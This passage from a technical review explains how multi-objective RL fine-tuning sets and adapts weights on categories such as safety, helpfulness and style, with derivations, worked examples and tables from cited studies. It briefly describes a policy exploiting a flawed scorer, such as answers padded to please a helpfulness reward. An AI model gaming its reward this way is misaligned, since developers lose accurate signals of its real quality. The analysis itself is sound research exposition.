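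$$w_{t+1,i}=\frac{w_{t,i}\,e^{\eta Q_{t,i}}}{\sum_j w_{t,j}\,e^{\eta Q_{t,j}}}$$

In the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.1 and $\eta$ was 3. Suppose fluency and correctness each have half the weight. Fluency rises from 3.0 to 3.2 on the judge's 0-to-5 scale, its spread falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and correctness doesn't change. The gain for fluency is 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21, and its new weight is 65%. If the judge used a 0-to-1 scale, the same improvement would raise the weight to only 53%, so $\eta$ has to fit the scale of the scores.

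The update maximises $\sum_i Q_i w_i$ minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous weights. The penalty keeps each change small but, unlike the method for learned weights in the next section, doesn't tie the weights to values the developer chose.

If the formula measures each gain from one update to the next, the gains add up to the total gain since the start of training, so a category's weight depends on that total and its starting weight. A category that improved quickly and then stopped keeps its extra weight until others catch up. A safety score stuck at 80% would lose weight to any category that was improving, even though it most needed improvement. SA-MRPO would instead keep a high weight on a stuck category, even if the policy couldn't learn it.

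SPARD also changes how much each type of prompt counts. For each type (code, knowledge questions, text rewriting and creative writing), it measures how widely the responses' scores vary in each preference category. It then gives more weight in the loss to the types whose scores vary most in the currently important categories. If two types have spreads of 0.6 and 0.5 in one category, SPARD's formula splits that category's share between them at 73% and 27%.

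In Zhi and colleagues' chat experiments, where none of the eight categories was safety, SPARD raised Qwen2.5-7B's seven-benchmark average from 48.5 with equal weights to 50.0, and Qwen3-8B's from 62.2 to 63.7. They also tested the two parts separately. These are averages over the five benchmarks in that test:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55.9 | 67.0 |
| Changing category weights only | 56.5 | 67.4 |
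| Changing prompt weights only | 57.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 58.0 | 68.9 |

Adjusting the category weights alone added only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and adjusting the prompt weights helped more. On the same five benchmarks, SPARD's total gain over equal weights was 0.9 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 1.2 for one with 14 billion and 0.2 for one with 32 billion. Zhi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

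### Rewarding an advance of the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues propose a rule for developers who have already chosen weights. It uses hypervolume, which for two categories is the area of all score combinations that at least one saved policy matches or beats. Policies W, X and Y from the earlier table, with scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), cover an area of 0.41 measured from zero. A new policy at (0.4, 0.4) adds nothing because X already covers it. One at (0.6, 0.6) adds 0.07.

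After every training step, the method tests the policy on a validation set, calculates the added hypervolume $\Delta HV$ and multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the policy adds nothing to the front and about 0.60 if it adds 0.07. The weights themselves stay fixed. The multiplier is meant to strengthen updates while the policy is reaching new trade-offs.

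But the same multiplier applies to every response, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. With standard GRPO, the method can therefore only have an effect if the reward itself includes a KL penalty that the multiplier does not scale. Lu and colleagues still report differences for GRPO. At an accuracy weight of 0.5, for example, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and responses shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. If the multiplier did cancel in these runs, differences of this size are ordinary variation between runs, and similar gains elsewhere in the paper could be too.

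With REINFORCE, the multiplier changes the advantages, but AdamW removes much of the effect. The method improved all three categories at two of the three weight settings. At equal weights, it lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 78.8%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the multiplier was too high there and made the updates too aggressive. The method hardly changed how many training steps the policy needed to reach its best trade-offs.

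### When gradients conflict

Score statistics show that a category has room to improve, but it takes gradients to show whether improving it will damage another. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (3, −1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. Their dot product is −3 − 1 = −4. Because it is negative, a small step along either gradient makes the other category worse.

Adding the two gradients gives (2, 0). Each category changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient with this update, which is +6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety. Safety gets worse even though it has the same weight as helpfulness. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of $w$, safety changes at a rate of $2w-4$ and helpfulness at $10-4w$. Both improve only when $w$ is between 2 and 2.5.

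Wang and colleagues give the general condition. With gradients $g_k$ and weights $\tilde w_k$, a small step makes category $a$ worse when

$$\sum_{k\ne a}\tilde w_k\,g_a^\top g_k<-\tilde w_a\lVert g_a\rVert^2$$

Lowering the weight of a saturated category makes this more likely, because it shrinks the right-hand side. SA-MRPO has no safeguard against the resulting decline, since it raises the weight again only after the category's average score has fallen.

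### Changing the weights with gradients

The gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues compares each category's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. Its influence score and weight update are

$$I_i=g_i^\top\sum_k g_k,\qquad w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change. A category's influence score is the squared length of its gradient plus the dot products of that gradient with the other categories' gradients. A category therefore gains weight if it still has a large gradient or if improving it helps the rest. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by looking for the weights that most improve the unweighted sum of all the categories at the next step. They intend it for developers who have no preferred weights.

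This objective doesn't protect a category that conflicts with a stronger one. In the two-parameter example, helpfulness has an influence score of 6 and safety has −2. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$ and equal starting weights, one update moves the weights to 69% for helpfulness and 31% for safety. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates have a finite sum, but the bound can be too large to guarantee safety a useful share.

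On their mathematics task, the weight on conciseness soon fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table compares the results with fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the others. The last column comes from the fixed-weight runs in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one and left the usual clipping in place:

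| Algorithm | Fixed weights, decaying rate | Gradient-based weights, decaying rate | Fixed weights, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.5%, 842 tokens | 83.6%, 650 tokens | 83.7%, 650 tokens |
| REINFORCE | 75.5%, 1,361 tokens | 80.2%, 1,202 tokens | 77.8%, 676 tokens |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 824 tokens | 82.0%, 701 tokens | 83.0%, 565 tokens |

With the same training settings, the gradient-based method usually gave a better trade-off than fixed weights and needed about six fewer training steps on average. With GRPO and RLOO, this advantage disappeared when the fixed-weight runs used the other settings. With REINFORCE, the gradient-based method led to more accurate but much longer answers. The training settings seem to matter at least as much as the weighting rule.

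Lu and colleagues also tested both their methods on SafeSQL, where a model writes database code that has to return the right results and resist injection attacks. They used the same constant learning rate for every method. In their plots, both methods reach better combinations of accuracy and security than fixed weights, and the gradient-based method does best. Secure code is closer to a safety category than short answers are, but it is very different from a chat model's refusals.

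The method needs a separate gradient for each category, which is expensive. He and colleagues measured the cost on tool calling with two categories:

| Method with GRPO | Time per step, 1.5 billion | Time per step, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 69 seconds | 119 seconds |
| SAW | 70 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Gradient-based weights | 180 seconds | 344 seconds |

More categories would require even more computation. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using gradients from only the middle layers of the model. They also had to turn off clipping almost entirely, because the derivation assumes that the total gradient is a weighted sum of the categories' gradients.

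### Choosing a direction that avoids the conflict

Other methods look for an update that improves every category. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization, or GAPO, a 2025 method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, rescales the category gradients and combines them by multiple-gradient descent. In its basic form, multiple-gradient descent picks non-negative weights that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

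$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\lVert\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big\rVert^2$$

In the two-parameter example, the solution is a weight of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. The combined gradient is (0.2, 0.4), and its dot product with each category's gradient is 0.2, so both categories improve at the same rate. If the shortest combination has zero length, no small step can improve all the categories at once.

The basic form does not account for which category the developer cares about, and it gives more weight to categories with short gradients. If the safety gradient in the example shrinks to a tenth of its length, safety gets 96% of the weight and the update becomes tiny. A nearly saturated category often has a short gradient, so this method can do the opposite of SAW.

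Lu and colleagues tested PAMA, a method that applies the same principle, on their mathematics task. Training with it gave only 34% to 38% accuracy and answers of more than 1,900 tokens. The researchers had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public, so these results may reflect a fault in that version rather than in the idea.

RACO, which Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, builds on conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from 2021. That method starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update $d$ that most improves the worst-off category:

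$$\max_d\;\min_k\;g_k^\top d\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert d-g_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

A larger $c$ allows a bigger departure from the average. RACO adds clipping to limit the correction. RACO learns directly from preference pairs, as DPO does, so it needs no reward model. Each category can have its own pairs and gradient. The score-based rules in this section can't work in that setting because there are no category rewards to measure. Chen, Li and colleagues applied RACO to summarisation and safety.

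The table gives the rates of change that each rule produces in the two-parameter example. The conflict-averse rows leave out RACO's clipping:

| Rule | Update | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.5 | (1.00, 0.00) | +3.00 | −1.00 |
| Lu and colleagues, after one weight update | (1.76, −0.38) | +5.66 | −2.14 |
| Shortest combination | (0.20, 0.40) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Conflict-averse, c = 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | +1.59 | −0.29 |
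| Conflict-averse, c = 0.8 | (0.43, 0.57) | +0.74 | +0.13 |

Protecting safety considerably slows improvement in helpfulness. A developer who would accept a small loss of safety for a large gain in helpfulness might reasonably prefer one of the other updates.

No rule for adjusting the weights can improve every category when a model can only improve in one by getting worse in another. When Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics categories, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights during training helped little. They suspect that the models had already reached their limit in pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn both goals. For such cases, they call for methods for deciding which category should come first.

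## Learning the weights, with a KL penalty to hold them

The weights can be trained alongside the policy, with a separate objective, instead of being set by a fixed rule. That objective determines the weights' final values, and training the weights on the policy's objective gives bad results.

### Why the weights should not maximise the same reward

Let $u_k$ be the policy's average score in category $k$, and let $w_k$ be that category's weight, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The policy maximises $\sum_k w_k u_k$. Suppose we also choose the weights to maximise this sum. For any given policy, the sum is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score. The best choice is therefore to put all the weight on the category that already scores highest.

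For example, suppose a policy averages 0.6 for safety, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for style, and the developer starts with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted total is 0.59. Moving all the weight to style raises it to 0.90 without changing any responses. The policy then trains on style alone, so the style score probably rises further and nothing raises the other weights again.

Small steps only delay the concentration of weight on one category. A common update multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u_k}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $u_k$ is the category's score, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With $\eta=0.1$ and unchanged scores, style has 76% of the weight after 100 updates and 99% after 200.

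A category may also score highest because of the scale its scores are on. Adding 5 to every score from a Bradley–Terry reward model for style has no effect on the policy's update, but it guarantees that style gets the largest weight when the weights are learned. Standardising within each group doesn't solve this, because standardised scores average zero in every group, so every $u_k$ is zero and the weights get no signal. Learning weights this way requires unstandardised averages on a scale where equal numbers mean roughly equal quality across categories.

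### Weights that favour the worst category

Reversing the weights' objective gives

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_k w_k\,u_k(\pi)$$

The weights now move to the lowest-scoring category, and the policy has to raise that category's score. In the example, helpfulness gets all the weight until its score reaches the safety score.

Two methods from 2024 applied this idea to language models to protect groups of people. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits several reward models to annotators who disagree and maximises the score of the worst-served group. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, works directly on preference pairs and gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. The same mathematics applies if categories replace groups. Later work includes a game-theoretic version for general reinforcement learning by Byeon and colleagues (2025) and a method by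 Son and colleagues (2026) that chooses the worst-case weights while a language model generates its response.

In the sleeping-tablet question, response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, it averages $0.4+0.5p$ for helpfulness and $0.9-0.6p$ for safety. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $p=5/11$, where both average 0.63. The weights settle at 6/11 for helpfulness and 5/11 for safety, where A and B have the same weighted score.

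As with the earlier mixture of W and Y, this balances only the averages, and each user still gets either A or B.

A pure max-min objective also ignores the developer's priorities. If the style score never rises above 0.4, style can take all the weight for the rest of training, however little it matters. Zhang and colleagues account for priorities by minimising the largest of the weighted losses $\lambda_s f_s$, where $f_s$ is the loss on objective $s$ and the developer chooses $\lambda_s$. Varying the $\lambda_s$ values reaches every point on the Pareto front, including parts that curve inwards, provided the optimiser solves each problem exactly. They apply this method to learning the weights of training examples, not of preference categories.

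### Fitting the weights to a separate target

A third objective for the weights is performance on something outside the training reward, such as a held-out set of responses that experts judged as a whole. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another:

$$\max_w\;U\big(\pi^*(w)\big),\qquad \pi^*(w)=\arg\max_\pi\sum_k w_k\,u_k(\pi)$$

The inner problem is to train a policy with the current weights. The outer problem is to find the weights whose trained policy does best on the target $U$. Style then gains weight only if training on it improves the experts' verdict, whereas before, a high style score was enough.

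Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the exact gradient of $U$ requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which take a great deal of computation to estimate from samples. Many earlier methods avoid second derivatives but solve the inner problem again almost completely before every change to the reward. For a language model, that could mean a reinforcement-learning run for each update of the weights.

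Zeng and colleagues update the reward and the policy in a single loop, using only first derivatives. They add a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes the inner problem easier to solve, and gradually remove it. They prove that the method converges to a point where small changes to the reward no longer help, but their worst-case bound on the number of samples grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by about 1,000. If the bonus stays, the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$, and halving the error multiplies it by eight. They also tested the method on a small grid world and used it to train a small language model to write happy tweets.

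A cheaper approximation looks only one training step ahead. If $g_k$ is the gradient of category $k$'s score and $g_U$ is the gradient of the target, a policy step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_k}\approx\alpha\,g_U^\top g_k$$

A category gains weight when its gradient points in a direction that also improves the target. The gradients in the earlier two-parameter example were (3, −1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. If the target's gradient is (0, 1), the dot products are −1 and +1, so weight moves to safety. In the same example, the gradient-based rule of Lu and colleagues moved weight to helpfulness.

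*AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) uses this approximation to learn a single weight for language models, which balances imitating worked solutions against reinforcement learning on correct answers. It learns the weight to increase reward on held-out problems. AMFT keeps the weight within fixed limits and also adjusts it according to how random the policy's outputs are, though the paper's text and printed formula give opposite directions for this adjustment. The same step could set category weights, but AMFT's experiments don't test this.

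Fixed limits matter because the one-step estimate is again linear in the weights, so the best choice at any given step is to put all the weight on one category unless small updates or some other restraint prevent it. The target $U$ also has to reflect the trade-off the developer wants. If $U$ adds up the same category scores with equal weights, the learned weights will only help maximize that sum.

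### Deriving the weight KL penalty

A weight KL penalty lets the weights respond to the scores while tying them to prior weights $w^0$ that the developer chose. With the weights maximising the reward, the objective is

$$\max_w\;\sum_k w_k u_k-\tau\sum_k w_k\ln\frac{w_k}{w_k^0}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k w_k=1$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the prior weights, and $\tau$ sets its strength. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint, setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

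$$u_k-\tau\left(\ln\frac{w_k}{w_k^0}+1\right)+\nu=0$$

Solving for $w_k$ gives $w_k^0\,e^{u_k/\tau}$ times a factor that is the same for every category. Because the weights sum to one,

$$w_k=\frac{w_k^0\,e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^0\,e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

This has the same form as the closed-form policy, with categories in place of responses and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. If the weights minimise the reward and pay the same penalty, the only change is a minus sign in the exponents. The table applies both versions to the example:

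| Weights | Safety (score 0.6) | Helpfulness (score 0.5) | Style (score 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Maximising, τ = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Maximising, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Minimising, τ = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Minimising, τ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

At $\tau=0.1$, the maximising version puts nearly all the weight on style, and the minimising version puts almost none on it. At $\tau=1$, both stay close to the prior. The penalty limits the damage from a badly chosen objective, but the objective still determines which way the weights move.

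A developer can choose $\tau$ from the largest acceptable change. The ratio between two weights changes by a factor of $e^{(u_i-u_j)/\tau}$. If every score lies between 0 and 1, that factor can't exceed $e^{1/\tau}$, which is 2.7 at $\tau=1$ and about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$. The lowest weight that category $k$ can reach is

$$\frac{w_k^0}{w_k^0+(1-w_k^0)\,e^{1/\tau}}$$

If safety has a prior weight of 0.5 and scores range from 0 to 1, the KL penalty keeps the learned weight on safety above about 0.27 at $\tau=1$ and 0.38 at $\tau=2$. If scores range from 0 to 10, $\tau$ has to be ten times as large to give the same protection.

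The formula also explains why the weights collapse even with small steps. With constant scores, repeating the update $e^{\eta u_k}$ for $t$ steps gives exactly the penalised solution for $\tau=1/(\eta t)$. After 100 steps at $\eta=0.1$, $\tau$ is 0.1, so both calculations give style a weight of 76%. Each further step lowers $\tau$ and reduces the influence of the starting weights. An explicit KL penalty on the weights keeps $\tau$ fixed however long training lasts.

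Lu and colleagues update their weights in the same way, but their learning rates have a finite sum, so the starting weights always keep some influence. In that sense, the learning-rate schedule partly acts as a KL penalty on the weights.

### A weight KL penalty in a tutoring system

One explicit use of the penalty during training comes from outside language models. In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, Yuh and Jain (2026) used a tutoring system to teach 40 people to land a simulated drone. Before each attempt, the system chose whether to help with the controls and what tone of feedback to give. Its three goals were to match the learner's confidence to their performance, match their workload to their performance, and move them to a higher stage of skill.

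After each phase of ten attempts, the system measured how badly it was missing each goal, which gives a loss $V_i$. It turned these losses into target weights $\tilde w_i\propto e^{\kappa V_i}$, so that the goal with the largest loss gets the most weight, and then minimised

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\tilde w)+c\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,w^0)$$

(The paper calls the coefficient $\beta$.) The solution is a geometric compromise between target and prior:

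$$w_i\propto\tilde w_i^{\,1/(1+c)}\,(w_i^0)^{\,c/(1+c)}$$

Yuh and Jain set $c$ to 0.01 so that the weights could adapt quickly. At that value the prior has almost no influence. The first two losses are squared gaps on a scale of 0 to 100, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. If confidence is off by 10 points and workload by 5, the losses are 100 and 25, and the target weight for confidence is about 140 million times the one for workload. With equal prior weights, the penalty reduces this ratio to about 115 million. Limiting it to two to one would require a $c$ of about 26. The system takes a fixed number of gradient steps, so its actual weights may have been less extreme than these.

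The learned weights differed between learners. They consistently favoured confidence for nine learners, workload for eight and skill for seven. For the other sixteen, the main priority changed during the session. The learners whose weights consistently favoured workload finished with an average score of 934 out of 1,000, and those whose weights consistently favoured skill finished with 652.

These differences are little evidence of whether adapting the weights helped. The system gives weight to skill when a learner's scores are low or inconsistent, so weaker learners were likely to end up in the skill group. Improvement between the first and last attempts did not differ significantly between the groups. Every participant had adaptive weights, and Yuh and Jain acknowledge that the design can't show whether learners whose priorities changed did better than they would have with a static policy.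 The study shows that a penalised weight update can run in a real system, but the penalty was too weak for the study to test its effect.

### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence for language models comes from text generation, not training. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, adjust the weights on a user's preferences while a model writes its response, without changing the model's parameters. The method repeats these steps for every token:

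1. It runs the model once with no preference in the prompt and once for each preference, such as "use concise language".
2. For each preference, it measures how much more likely the preference prompt made the tokens written so far. The sum of these log-ratios serves as the score $\hat R_k$.
3. It sets the weights to $w_k\propto w_k^0\,e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}$, where $w^0$ are the weights the user asked for.
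4. It combines the runs' token probabilities using these weights, along with those from a run whose prompt lists every preference.
5. A further optimisation step strengthens the combined preference signal, and the method then picks the next token.

Step 3 is the minimising version of the weight KL penalty, so a preference that the response has neglected gains weight. Luo and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen3-0.6B. Each prompt came with four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o scored the response on each from 1 to 5:

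| Version | Average score | Lowest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Fixed weights | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| No further optimisation | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Fixed weights, no further optimisation | 2.73 | 1.62 |

Adjusting the weights raised the average by about 0.1 in both comparisons. It raised the lowest score by 0.07 with the further optimisation and by 0.21 without it. These gains are small, and they were measured on only part of the dataset with the smallest of the four models. In a separate test, $\tau=1$ worked better than smaller or larger values, which suggests that a moderate KL penalty on the weights is better than a very weak or overly strong one.

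The scores in step 2 are sums over all the tokens so far. If one preference is ahead by 0.01 per token, the gap is 0.5 after 50 tokens and 5 after 500. At $\tau=1$, these gaps reduce its weight relative to the other by factors of 1.6 and 148. In practice the shift in weight should slow the growth of the gap, but the user's chosen weights still influence a long response less than a short one. Averaging over the tokens would avoid this, but the gaps would then be so small that $\tau$ would have to be much lower.

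RVPO, the soft-minimum method of Montero and colleagues, provides indirect evidence from training. Putting the minimising weights back into their own objective gives

$$-\tau\ln\sum_k w_k^0\,e^{-u_k/\tau}$$

With equal prior weights and $\tau=1/k$, this is RVPO's advantage formula. RVPO can therefore be read as choosing weights for each response, with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2.0 during training lowers $\tau$ from 2 to 0.5. RVPO's results on medical questions, described earlier, are encouraging but depended heavily on the schedule for $k$.

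Neither MATO nor RVPO tests the most relevant case, training a policy for safety and helpfulness while the weights move around unequal priors. Such a test would compare several values of $\tau$ with training at the fixed prior weights. Until someone runs it, the argument for a KL penalty on the weights in language-model training rests mainly on the mathematics.

### Two KL penalties that do different jobs

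The weight KL penalty and the policy KL penalty are easy to confuse because they have the same form. They limit different things:

| | Policy KL penalty | Weight KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance measured between | The trained policy and the reference model | The learned weights and the prior weights |
| Coefficient | β | τ |
| What it limits | How far the model's behaviour moves | How far the category priorities move |
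| Effect of a very large coefficient | The model hardly changes | The weights stay at the prior |
| Failure it can't prevent | Training towards the wrong priorities | Exploiting a faulty scorer at the right priorities |

The sleeping-tablet question shows why neither replaces the other. Suppose the developer wants equal weights but the learned weights collapse onto helpfulness. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy chooses A this often:

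| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights held at 0.5 and 0.5 | 38% | 49% |
| Weights collapsed onto helpfulness | 99% | 62% |

A larger $\beta$ makes the collapse less harmful, but the policy still moves towards A when it should move towards B. It also weakens the training that the developer wanted. Holding the weights corrects the direction, so the developer can use $\beta$ to control the size of the change.

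Even if the weights never move, the policy can still exploit flaws in the scorers. If the helpfulness scorer rewards padding, for example, the answers can keep getting longer, and only the KL penalty on the policy limits that drift.

Developers sometimes drop one of the penalties for technical reasons. Lu and colleagues left the policy KL penalty out of the reward in their gradient-based runs because their derivation holds only if the total reward is a plain weighted sum of the categories.

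### Raising a weight until the policy meets a limit

Some requirements are limits, such as at most 1% unsafe responses, and for these the weight can be whatever the limit requires. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a weight for safety. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and solves

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le 0$$

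Here $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost minus the permitted level. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,J_C(\pi)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Safe RLHF updates its logarithm, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

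The policy update divides by $1+\lambda$, so helpfulness has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and safety has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the average cost is 0.3 above the limit, $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.03. This raises the multiplier $\lambda$ to 1.03 and safety's weight from 50% to 50.7%.

Unlike max-min weights, the multiplier can fall towards zero once the policy meets the limit comfortably, and training can then concentrate on helpfulness. However, the step in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. With an excess cost of 0.3, raising the multiplier to 1 takes about 33 updates from 0.5 but about 3,300 from 0.01. A long safe period can therefore leave the method slow to respond to new violations, which a minimum value for $\lambda$ would prevent.

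The multiplier can also oscillate, because it adds up past violations and the policy takes time to respond. Consider a simplified model in which a multiplier of exactly 1 keeps the share of unsafe responses constant and the limit is 12%. At each step, the multiplier rises by 0.01 for every percentage point above the limit, and then the share falls by 1 point for every 0.1 that the multiplier is above 1:

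| Step | Multiplier | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.32 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 15 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.02 | 22% |

When the policy first meets the limit, the multiplier is near its peak, so the share keeps dropping, down to 2%. By then the multiplier has fallen back to about 1, and it keeps falling while violations increase again. Real training has some damping, partly from the policy KL penalty, so the swings may shrink over time. A smaller $\alpha$ makes them slower. Averaging the cost over several batches reduces noise but adds delay, which tends to make the swings worse.

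Some averaging may be unavoidable with strict limits. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% produces about ten unsafe responses in a batch of 1,024, and the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The multiplier will react to much of this noise.

In principle, a developer can calculate the multiplier before training, as Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. For any $\lambda$, the closed-form policy gives the probability each response would have after training, so the developer can estimate average safety by reweighting samples from the reference model. The developer then looks for the $\lambda$ at which the estimate meets the limit.

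On the sleeping-tablet question, suppose average safety has to reach 0.75 with $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities. The policy must then choose B 75% of the time, for odds of three to one. B is 0.5 less helpful and 0.6 safer, so

$$\frac{-0.5+0.6\lambda}{0.1}=\ln3,\qquad\lambda\approx1.02$$

Average safety would be 0.66 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.80 at $\lambda=1.1$. This sensitivity is another reason a multiplier learned during training can overshoot. Calculating the multiplier in advance avoids having to adjust it during training, but it only works if the reference model's samples include enough good responses and training gets close to the ideal policy.

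### Constrained methods from 2025 and 2026

A limit on the average cost lets the policy offset a dangerous answer to one prompt by being overcautious on others. If nine prompts have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and the policy meets a limit of zero. Rectified Policy Optimization (Peng et al., 2025) applies the limit to each prompt and penalises only violations. It sets the negative costs to zero before averaging, so the average in this example is 0.9 and the policy is still penalised for the tenth prompt.

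Girgis and colleagues (2026) combined the multiplier with GRPO. They set the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost equals the violation rate. A developer can then state the limit as a percentage instead of choosing a threshold on an arbitrary cost scale.

The order of normalisation matters more here than with fixed weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ can only settle at the right level if raising it slightly leads to slightly fewer violations. In the grid world used by Girgis and colleagues, summing before normalising gave almost the full effect at a weight of 0.01, which leaves the multiplier little room to adjust. They therefore standardise the reward and costs separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. Their grid-world and driving experiments support the mechanism but not any particular result for a chat model.

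### Predicting the weights from the prompt

Most of the training methods in this section use the same weights for every prompt, but safety should probably count for more on a medical question than on a request for a poem. The small network in the *Preference Orchestrator* method of Liu and colleagues, a different group from the developers of GDPO, learns to set the weights for each prompt without any labels for them. Its training data are ordinary preference pairs, and the method works as follows:

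1. For each prompt, it takes the response that people preferred and discards the other.
2. Each category's reward model scores the preferred response.
3. A softmax converts the scores into target weights, $w_k^*\propto e^{r_k/\tau}$.
4. The network learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone, by minimising the KL divergence between its output and the target.
5. During reinforcement learning, the predicted weights replace the fixed ones in the weighted sum.

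The case for this signal is that people preferred the response because it balanced the qualities well, so its scores should show which qualities matter for that prompt. But a high score on a quality doesn't show that the quality influenced the choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.6 for safety, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for style, and the rejected one scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The two differ only on safety, yet at $\tau=1$ style gets the largest target weight, 41%, compared with 31% for safety and 28% for helpfulness.

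The targets are the maximising solution from the weight KL derivation with equal prior weights. They are therefore also sensitive to units: adding 1 to every score from one reward model multiplies that category's weight relative to the others by $e^{1/\tau}$. A network trained on the differences between preferred and rejected responses would avoid both problems.

The results are nevertheless good. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with separate reward models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the responses. The first two columns are win rates against a reference model, with the first one corrected for length, and the last is a score out of 10:

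| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
| PPO with one reward model | 39.8% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| WPO, a method related to DPO | 40.1% | 62.0% | 7.81 |
| Four categories, equal weights | 44.8% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Four categories, predicted weights | 50.4% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

Predicted weights beat equal weights by 5.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 19.3 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard figure probably overstates the benefit, because the equal-weight model did worse than supervised fine-tuning on two of the three benchmarks. The lead over WPO on Arena-Hard is only 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues didn't try fixed weights equal to the average of the predicted ones. That would show whether the weights need to vary between prompts or whether equal weights were a bad choice.

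A second experiment is closer to safety training. It used LLaMA-7B with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The method in this case was supervised fine-tuning with the weights written into the prompt, and the network chose the weights for new training examples. The comparison method, Rewards-in-Context, draws its training preferences at random. At test time every category had equal weight, so the results reflect the network's effect on training only:

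| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.76 | −0.35 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.03 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| Predicted weights | 0.47 | 1.28 | 1.03 |

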